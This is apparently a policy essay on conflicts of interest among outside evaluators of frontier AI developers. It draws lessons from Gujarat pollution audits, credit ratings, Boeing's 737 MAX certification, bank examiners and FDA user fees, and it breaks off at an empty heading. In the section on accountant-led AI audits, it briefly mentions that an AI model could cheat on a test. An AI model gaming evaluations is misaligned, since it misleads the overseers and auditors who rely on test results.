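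Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received from a programme at RAND. That programme had been paid for by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that anyone intended the money for METR. This is a much weaker tie than the tokens, because a donor two steps away has no obvious way to influence a particular report.

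Other evaluators may face more ordinary commercial pressures. Apollo and Transluce also make software for analysing or monitoring AI agents, and an AI developer could be a valuable customer. An evaluator that hopes to sell to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the developer pays nothing for the evaluation.

### Access

Evaluators probably depend on AI companies most for access, since donations can't replace it. Gyges writes that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them "if they don't play nice". They would then lose the evidence that makes their reports worth reading.

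This could bias the reports that reach the public even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and criticise 80% of borderline safety cases, while the other half are lenient and criticise 20%. If a developer drops every evaluator that criticises it, 80% of those remaining after one round are lenient, and 94% after two.

METR's experience is evidence against this worry. In May, METR published its judgment that the evidence in an Anthropic risk report was inadequate, and in October Anthropic gave METR more access. METR also published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences between them. An investigator would need a record much like this to show that a developer had softened a finding.

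It is only one case, however, and Anthropic had strong reasons to tolerate criticism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called on every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators and named METR as an example, so removing METR would have been very embarrassing. A company without such a public commitment could drop a critical evaluator more quietly.

Developers have a growning number of evaluators to choose from. Anthropic is in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. This helps if several teams examine the same model and publish separately, because a developer then gains little from silencing one of them. It is worse if each team sees a different part of the company and the developer can decide which gets the next contract.

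### Personal networks

METR investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and that METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs.

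METR's statement about funding is relevant to a financial conflict of interest but not to a personal one. The timing of Christiano's appointment is a better answer, because it means the investigator's spouse was not on the board of the company's foundation during the investigation. A complete answer would also include when discussions about the board seat began. None of this shows that the investigation was lenient. Judging that would require comparing METR's findings with the underlying evidence.

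METR wrote, in a disclosure quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

People in the industry reply that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to testing models, which is similar to the case for government agencies hiring from industry. Friendships may also help an evaluator, because an employee might tell a friend about a worrying result that they would not mention to a stranger. Accountants can follow strict rules partly because there are so many of them, but METR might have few experts left if it excluded everyone with a friend at a frontier developer. It could more easily keep the people with the closest ties off a particular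 investigation and disclose the other ties. Its policy is to disclose any conflicts it could not remove.

Gyges goes too far in calling Anthropic's choice of METR an attempt to sabotage regulation, and the essay provides no evidence of this. The essay is right that an overly friendly METR would not by itself be a case of regulatory capture, because METR neither makes nor enforces rules. It would contribute to capture if officials relied on METR's findings and wrote weaker rules as a result. The AI Office already pays METR to help it assess the risk of humans losing control of AI, so this is a realistic way for industry influence to reach a regulator.

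### Who may audit, and what "independent" means

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December to hire external auditors. Anthropic describes the pledge as covering "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling its own commitments under the accord. Both descriptions blur the distinction between an audit and an evaluation. Transluce, for example, is studying the quality of OpenAI's tests, so even an excellent report could leave open whether OpenAI has kept its promises.

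According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord has a large gap. It calls for independent assessments but does not define who is qualified to do them, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that helped design the safeguards under review.

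Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited audits of this kind, as the article discloses. If the accord required accreditation, Schellman would probably gain customers, while a nonprofit such as METR might have to change how it works or leave the market. In Stigler's theory, this is a common reason for an industry to want regulation. Desai's description of the gap is still correct, and most of the proposed remedies, such as disclosing commercial relationships and stating what the auditor did not examine, would apply equally to Schellman. Accreditation calls for more caution than the other remedies because its value depends on who grants it and what they test for.

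Private bodies are already moving into the evaluation of AI companies. Desai mentions a joint scheme from the American accountants' professional body (the AICPA) and a certification company called AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a firm's internal controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its own procedures, but they may not know how a model could cheat on a test. Desai concedes that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything.

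The companies and evaluators that define independence do so differently. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR accepts no money from the companies. OpenAI's protocols address conflicts of interest through disclosure and cool-off periods. A former employee who had sold all their shares could meet Anthropic's standard on equity the next day, but might still have to wait under a cool-off rule. Anthropic's standard is also hard to reconcile with embedding, since evaluators who work on a company's premises, with its equipment and data, depend on it for almost everything they need.

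Illinois's SB 315 will require annual outside audits starting in 2028. A developer will not be able to end these after a harsh report, as it could with a voluntary pilot. But if it may choose its own auditor, it can still look for a more lenient one the following year.

By the time the Illinois duty begins, the accord's auditors will have had a year to work, and they and the companies will have formed habits about how much an AI audit covers, how long it takes and what a passing report looks like. New York's legislators drew on practices that developers had adopted voluntarily, and auditors in Illinois may well do the same. Undemanding audits in 2027 could therefore weaken the compulsory ones without any change in the law.

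## Experiments on auditors paid by the firms they audit

An AI company that hires its own auditor follows the normal practice of other industries. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no market in which someone other than the audited firm hires the auditor. This leaves little to compare the practice with, so its effects are hard to measure. They therefore worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to try a different system on about half of a group of industrial plants.

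### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring highly polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure water and air pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. To deter cheating, the court required audit teams to be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator decertify an auditor for a false report.

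Audit prices suggest that many auditors did not take all the measurements. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees, and people in the business said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

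1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

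Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about four fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old one, auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit for airborne particles (between 75% and 100% of it), but the colleges found only 19% there. Because real pollution levels did not cluster under the limit, the cluster in the auditors' reports can't be explained by regulatory capture in which the industry persuaded officials to set a limit that most plants could just meet.

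Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance under the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

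The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because only the worst polluters cleaned up. The regulator usually kept its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest audits when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty.

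The experiment does not show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all four. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and some changes would probably have failed alone. If a common pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can choose lenient ones. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to take the measurements. Without re-checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and invent the numbers.

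Auditors in the new system reported more pollution in the first year, before the accuracy bonus existed. When the bonus began, their readings rose by another 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

### Random inspections worked less well

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly when an experiment doubled the rate of inspections at some Indian plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits randomly. The experiment tested whether regulators should choose inspection targets at random, as they might want to if random assignment makes auditors more honest. Random selection would stop a captured inspector from staying away from a friend's plant.

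According to a 2014 version of the paper, the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite plants given extra inspections for violations, but Duflo and colleagues found that it was no more likely to identify extreme polluters. The regulator already concentrated on the plants it suspected. Half of all plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspecting a plant the regulator chooses reduces pollution three times as much as inspecting a random one. That figure comes from simulations with a model they fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the experimental result.

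Targeting helps inspectors reach more extreme polluters with the same number of inspections. If 10 plants out of 100 are extreme polluters, 20 random inspections will reach two of them on average, while 20 inspections by someone whose suspicions are right 40% of the time will reach eight.

The two experiments are consistent because different people had discretion in each. Plants used their choice of auditor to get lenient reports, while the regulator used its choice of plants mostly to find polluters. A captured regulator might have used that choice to protect polluters instead. For AI, the results suggest using random checks to keep auditors honest but letting officials decide which models to examine most closely.

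### Auditors can be biased without knowing it

A Gujarat auditor who invented a reading must have known it was false. The theoretical article *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) is instead about people who believe they are being fair. It argues that pressure to please clients builds up gradually and that most professionals don't notice it slanting their conclusions, a process it calls "moral seduction".

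*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which 139 auditors at a large accounting firm judged five cases where the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that they were the company's external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those in the auditor role approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those in the investor role. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

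This is modest evidence from imaginary cases. The two groups also put values on the disputed items, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the experiment probably understates the problem, since it involved no real client or fee and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In two further experiments, ordinary participants represented one side in the sale of a company and then gave a private estimate of its value. They could earn more by matching the estimate of an impartial expert panel, but their estimates still favoured their own side. Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their biased assessments. If so, punishing auditors for lying will not be enough, because some of them do not think they are lying.

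Nelson wanted more data before such research was used to justify changing the rules for accountants. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that waiting was riskier than reform and that the auditing industry had exploited arguments like Nelson's. The industry had already resisted reform in 2000, when the SEC, the American securities regulator, proposed limiting the consulting work that auditors could do for their clients. The large accounting firms lobbied hard and sharply increased their political donations. Moore and colleagues recount that members of Congress then pressed the SEC to weaken the plan. The final rule mostly required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. The Gujarat experiment has since supplied some of the data Nelson wanted, though for a much simpler kind of audit.

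### When bond issuers started paying for ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. This is more like judging an AI model's safety than measuring pollution is. Investors originally paid for the ratings of corporate bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For those four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P to rate the same bonds.

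*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds issued from 1971 to 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers, then rose to match them. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved an issuer $51,000 a year in interest. Only bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit got higher ratings, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please the customers who paid it most or were most worried about their ratings.

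However, another study of the same change, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), found that agencies became relatively better at predicting default once issuers paid them. It attributes this to agencies getting more private information when they have a contract with the issuer, so some of the higher ratings may have been deserved.

Both studies could be right, because a paid rater may learn more about a company and also go easier on it. The same may be true of evaluators who work closely with AI developers. But the extra information may not prevent bias from growing over time. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies with shorter ones, but did not default less often.

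Having someone other than the audited firm pay does not remove every conflict of interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) finds that the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which charges investors, tends to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want high ratings for such bonds because the rules let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. A better payer for an audit is someone who loses money or authority if the audit is wrong.

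### When a third rating agency arrived

Moody's and S&P long dominated the credit rating market, and many policymakers expected more competition to improve ratings. Fitch then grew through mergers and new business. In the median industry, it issued less than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) could therefore check whether Moody's and S&P changed more where they faced more competition.

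Credit ratings changed as Fitch's market share grew, mostly for the worse. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, or one in nine after adjusting for differences between companies. Ratings also became less useful for predicting default. Companies rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated "investment-grade" where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large one.

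Becker and Milbourn think competition weakened the rating agencies' reason to protect their reputations. An agency that inflates a rating pleases a customer now but risks losing future business if the borrower defaults. If rivals will take much of that business anyway, the agency has less to lose. This matters most when mistakes take years to discover.

Later studies give mixed support for this result. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. But HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023) describes a study in which S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose, relative to its ratings in other countries, after a local competitor gained official recognition in the US. For government bonds, *Does competition improve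 sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another rival, DBRS, did. Competition seems to have improved the quality of insurance companies' ratings, according to a study that Becker and Milbourn mention. The evidence doesn't show that competition always makes ratings worse, but it gives no reason to expect that having more AI auditors would improve audits if developers choose among them.

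### Does this apply to AI?

Gujarat's auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants in the same way, so a large gap between their results usually meant that the auditor had cheated or been careless. But two competent AI testers can get very different scores from the same model, so an auditor whose pay depended on matching a second tester might copy that tester's methods, including the mistakes.

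The Gujarat approach should still work for the factual parts of an AI audit, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or monitored every copy of a model. It is much less useful for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The accounting experiment is a better guide to that judgment, and it suggests that auditors will lean towards the client even when they try to be fair.

An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, so it could expect about three re-checks a year. At the same rate, an AI auditor with two clients would face one every two and a half years on average. Each re-check would also cost far more than in Gujarat, since a second team would need access to the company and time to understand it. Re-checking a random sample of findings within every audit would make more sense.

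The penalty for a false finding also has to be large enough to make hiding a problem unprofitable. If an auditor could keep a $2 million contract by hiding a problem, and had a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be at least $10 million. Re-checking half of all findings would reduce the minimum to $4 million.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. Frontier AI has only a handful of credible evaluators. Random assignment would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator, but it would not help much if all the evaluators hoped to work with the same few companies.

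One advantage of a small market is that each auditor has a more valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues make this point but add that even very concentrated markets have failed to keep reports reliable without a regulator watching. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when a client's business takes a long time to learn, as it would for an AI auditor. The credit rating evidence is a reason not to make these assignments too long.

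The law allowed Gujarat's regulator to close a plant that did not file an audit and cut off its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of plants in the study filed none in a typical year, some because they had closed or claimed to be exempt. The new system did not significantly change this share, and the researchers suspected that especially dirty plants were among those avoiding audits under the old system.

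AI developers can avoid scrutiny more easily than firms that must be audited, since most outside evaluations of AI are voluntary. But the finding still applies that auditors report more honestly when the company they audit cannot decide whether they keep their work. For AI evaluators, this means protecting their access to the systems they evaluate as well as their pay.

Honest audits reduced pollution only at plants that had reason to fear the regulator. With a penalty as small as California's, an accurate report might alert the state to a danger without leading the company to fix it.

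## Case histories: delegated oversight in aviation, banking and medicines

Case histories cover longer periods than the Gujarat experiment did, and they sometimes draw on internal company emails that investigators used legal powers to obtain. Three American cases each resemble one part of AI oversight. Aircraft makers certify much of their own work, as most providers of high-risk AI systems will under the EU AI Act. Bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, much like embedded AI evaluators. Drug companies pay fees that fund the review of their products, as large AI developers will in New York.

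### Aviation: employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new American aircraft but has too few engineers to check everything. It has delegated some of this work for more than 50 years. Under the current system, the FAA authorises a company such as Boeing, and selected employees, still paid by Boeing, act on the FAA's behalf, for example by deciding whether a part meets the safety rules. The FAA is supposed to delegate routine matters and do its own review of anything new or safety-critical, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer to find out what is new or critical.

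In March 2017 the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new flight-control software called MCAS. It could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. The rules did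 not require Boeing to disclose the test.

In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds, and hours later it asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved the removal did not learn about the more powerful version until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the change to MCAS with the request to remove it from the manual.

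Boeing surveyed its delegated employees in November 2016, and more than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39% had felt undue pressure, most of them more than once, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's chief executive later pointed out that 97% understood how to report pressure, but knowing how to report it does little good if many employees are afraid to. In a 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% thought the agency delegated too much. Among those who worked on aircraft certification, 56% thought outside influence was affecting safety.

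### Was the FAA captured?

In the House report, the committee's Democratic staff explicitly blamed "regulatory capture". Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. An international panel had already criticised the FAA's limited awareness of MCAS and the "undue pressures" on Boeing's delegated staff (AIN, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019).

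A 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS, even though the agency and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

The MAX comes closest of the three cases to meeting Carpenter's standard of proof. The harm is undisputed, and the 2013 plan shows that Boeing wanted to avoid scrutiny. In a 2021 agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. Such deception fits the definition of capture, since companies can influence officials by controlling what they see.

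The 737 MAX case looks more like a company misleading its regulator than a regulator taking the company's side. The House committee did find cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. Those disputes concerned rudder cables on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, and neither issue caused the crashes.

The two problems need different remedies. Limits on officials taking jobs at Boeing might have made FAA managers tougher, but the managers still would not have known about the ten-second test. They would have learned of it if Boeing had been required to disclose every relevant test result. American AI laws mostly do not require this, so an AI developer could lawfully keep a similar result to itself.

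### The 2020 reform and its results

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The Act required the FAA to limit companies' interference with their delegated employees, set up an expert panel, and allowed larger penalties for undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Earlier penalties had been small. Boeing settled two cases of alleged pressure for $1.21 million, and in 2015 it paid $12 million to settle a larger group of violations, about 0.015% of its gross profits over the period when most of them happened.

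The panel's findings, published as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, credit Boeing with reorganising its delegated unit in a way that reduced opportunities for retaliation against the unit's employees. But the panel also found that Boeing could still punish them through their pay or their place in the furlough order. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

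The FAA also struggled to use its new rules. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that Boeing was reporting allegations of undue pressure within seven days, down from almost six months, but often left out details the FAA needed. The FAA had closed only 14 of 34 cases, after an average of 335 days each. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days, although the FAA's target was 75.

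Meanwhile, FAA managers were trying to give Boeing more authority. The agency had stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, the final approval for each finished aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In August 2023 managers asked to return this task to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said quality had steadily improved. The inspector general analysed the same official's data for the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or almost three over the whole period.

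The managers did not know about the open investigations into undue pressure, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for returning the authority. Senior officials had not yet approved the request when a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024.

The agency may have made this request to help Boeing, which would suggest capture, or because it was disorganised and had lost track of its own files. The managers worked in a different group from the staff investigating the complaints, and the inspector general found poor communication between them.

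### Banking: examiners with desks inside the bank

Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks all year. These examiners can attend meetings, request documents and notice changes that an annual visit would miss. They also spend far more time with the bank's staff than with most colleagues at their own agency.

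After the 2008 financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out what had gone wrong with its bank supervision. For his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim interviewed about two dozen people, most of them New York Fed staff. He found that supervisors deferred too much to banks and so were less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. One employee said they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job.

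Beim also blamed the New York Fed's own culture, in which staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus weakened their findings. A bank could benefit from weaker findings without doing anything to cause them.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In one, examiners discussed Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander, which Segarra's boss considered legal but "shady". After they questioned Goldman about it, one examiner worried that sounding critical might discourage Goldman from telling them about such deals in future.

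That worry is striking because the New York Fed could legally demand the information. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer's permission has much more reason to worry.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her boss pressed her to change this finding, and the New York Fed fired her after seven months. She sued, claiming retaliation, but a court dismissed the case on legal grounds. The New York Fed rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had fired her for poor performance.

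The recordings are good evidence of deference, but they don't establish capture. Nobody has shown that the Santander deal broke the law, or that Goldman caused Segarra's dismissal. The extracts are a small part of one examiner's recordings at one bank. Beim's evidence is broader, but it consists of employees' opinions of their own organisation. Neither source includes a comparison of the New York Fed's decisions with those of examiners who were not based inside a bank.

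### Does moving examiners help?

Rotation is one of the usual defences against capture, and the best evidence on it comes from loan officers, whose job includes reporting on the borrowers they deal with. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Maria Liberti and Daniel Paravisini studied a bank in Argentina that regularly reassigned its loan officers. As reassignment approached, officers' reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. The officers apparently preferred to report a problem themselves rather than leave their successor to expose it.

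This suggests that an examiner should know in advance that a successor will see the same files. It does not show how rotation affects bank examiners, who regulate a firm rather than lend it money. Agarwal et al.'s comparison of state and federal bank supervisors comes closer, but in that study the agency changed as well as the people.

Banks can also become riskier when their supervisors are farther away. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), by Yadav Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela, found that after a US regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more heavily and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. This suggests that the local supervisors had not mainly been protecting the banks.

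Regulators can also lose knowledge when they rotate staff. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades known as the "London Whale". The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed examiners had identified risks in the office responsible and planned to examine it, but never did. One reason was that a 2011 reorganisation had replaced many of the people who understood that office.

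A sensible compromise for embedded AI evaluators would be to replace part of the team at fixed intervals. New members could question old judgments, while those who stayed would still know how the company works.

### Medicines: fees that come with deadlines

By the early 1990s, companies often waited more than two years for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide on a new medicine. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge them fees and hire more reviewers. In fiscal 2025 the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Industry fees now pay for roughly two thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines.

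A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so approving it does not earn the agency more. The pressure comes from the conditions attached to the fees. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry. The main goal is to decide on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six. Ayres and Braithwaite would want patient and consumer groups to take part in these negotiations, but the FDA only consults them separately.

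Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied the effects of these deadlines in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). The FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. The odds that a company later withdrew such a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high as for drugs approved at other times. This estimate is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). Drugs approved just before a deadline were also more likely to need a severe safety warning later.

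FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the pattern was not statistically significant after they corrected the errors. Carpenter and his colleagues reanalysed the data and stood by their conclusion. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2017 study of 222 new medicines, with safety problems about 1.9 times as frequent among those that the FDA approved close to a deadline.

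The FDA can meet its deadlines by rejecting drugs, so the deadlines do not force it to approve them. But a reviewer with unanswered questions may find a rejection hard to justify and have no time left to investigate. Difficult applications may also take longer to review and involve riskier drugs, which could explain part of the pattern.

Even if deadlines make some approvals worse, the fees may benefit patients overall. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Companies withdrew 3.5% of new drugs for safety reasons after the fees began, compared with 3.1% before. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that no more than 56,000 had been lost to unsafe drugs.

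The FDA depends on industry fees, the industry helps set the review deadlines, and, on the evidence of Carpenter's study, the deadlines probably make some decisions worse. This doesn't establish that industry money captured the agency. To show capture, a critic would need to identify a better rule that the industry had blocked, such as one that let reviewers extend a deadline more easily while keeping most of the gain in speed.

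New York's law does not require its AI office to negotiate targets with the developers that fund it. If developers later offered higher fees in return for faster decisions, the FDA's experience would be a reason for caution.

### What failures leave out

People investigated the MAX and the New York Fed because something had gone badly wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 agencies rely heavily on the firms they regulate, and every agency has a 5% chance of a disaster. On average, five agencies will have a disaster, and four of them will be ones that rely heavily on firms. Someone who studied only those five might blame this reliance, even though it did not affect the risk.

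After a disaster, investigators also find problems that nobody looks for elsewhere. The House committee examined Boeing's delegated unit but not those of other manufacturers, so it could not tell whether the share of employees who felt pressure, 39%, was unusual. The committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records, so its report is much better evidence of how delegation failed at Boeing than of how often delegation fails.

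The strongest example of delegation working well is the same FAA system over a longer period. Employees of American manufacturers helped certify most of the airliners that US airlines fly. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines carried hundreds of millions of people a year, and accidents killed two passengers. Even the inspector general's critical 2021 audit describes the FAA's safety record as historically excellent. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control explain much of this record, but it would be very unlikely if delegation usually led to dangerous aircraft.

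A recent trial compared delegation with direct inspection. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported comparable quality findings over eight months, whoever issued the certificates, and returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. Alternating weeks made the two groups of aircraft similar, so the comparison was much fairer than the one managers relied on in 2023.

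The trial has limits. The FAA's announcement gives no figures, and Boeing's employees knew the agency was watching. The trial would also probably have missed rare faults. If one aircraft in 500 had a serious defect, a group of 200 would have a 67% chance (0.998²⁰⁰) of containing none.

The FAA does not plan to rely on Boeing's signature alone. According to Airways, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford wants to move government staff deeper into the factories to watch production instead of only signing off finished aircraft. Aviation also has independent accident investigators, and foreign regulators can ground an aircraft themselves, as several did with the MAX before the FAA acted. An AI developer that certified its own models would face fewer such checks.

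## Studies that measure industry influence on AI policy

Researchers have studied how AI companies influence policy by interviewing experts, coding news articles and counting the sources in public comments because, unlike the Boeing investigators, they cannot demand internal emails. These methods detect different kinds of influence, which partly explains why their results disagree.

### What 17 interviews found in early 2024

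Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

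Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews. One example is telling officials that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China. Advocacy, which includes lobbying, private meetings and dinners, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered academic capture, in which companies shape university research through money and access to computers. Nine covered information management, such as OpenAI's decision to disclose less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

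A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics: "it feels like you're just losing". The officials in Hakenes and Schnabel's model are at a similar disadvantage.

Most interviewees feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against their competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. One of the three thought developers were not yet trying to do this because they had not managed to commercialise their products, which they have since done.

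The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, not how much influence passed through it. The sample was small and not random, so the difference between 15 and 13 means very little. Excluding company employees probably made it easier to find critics, but it also left out the people who knew what the companies were trying to achieve.

### What has changed since the interviews

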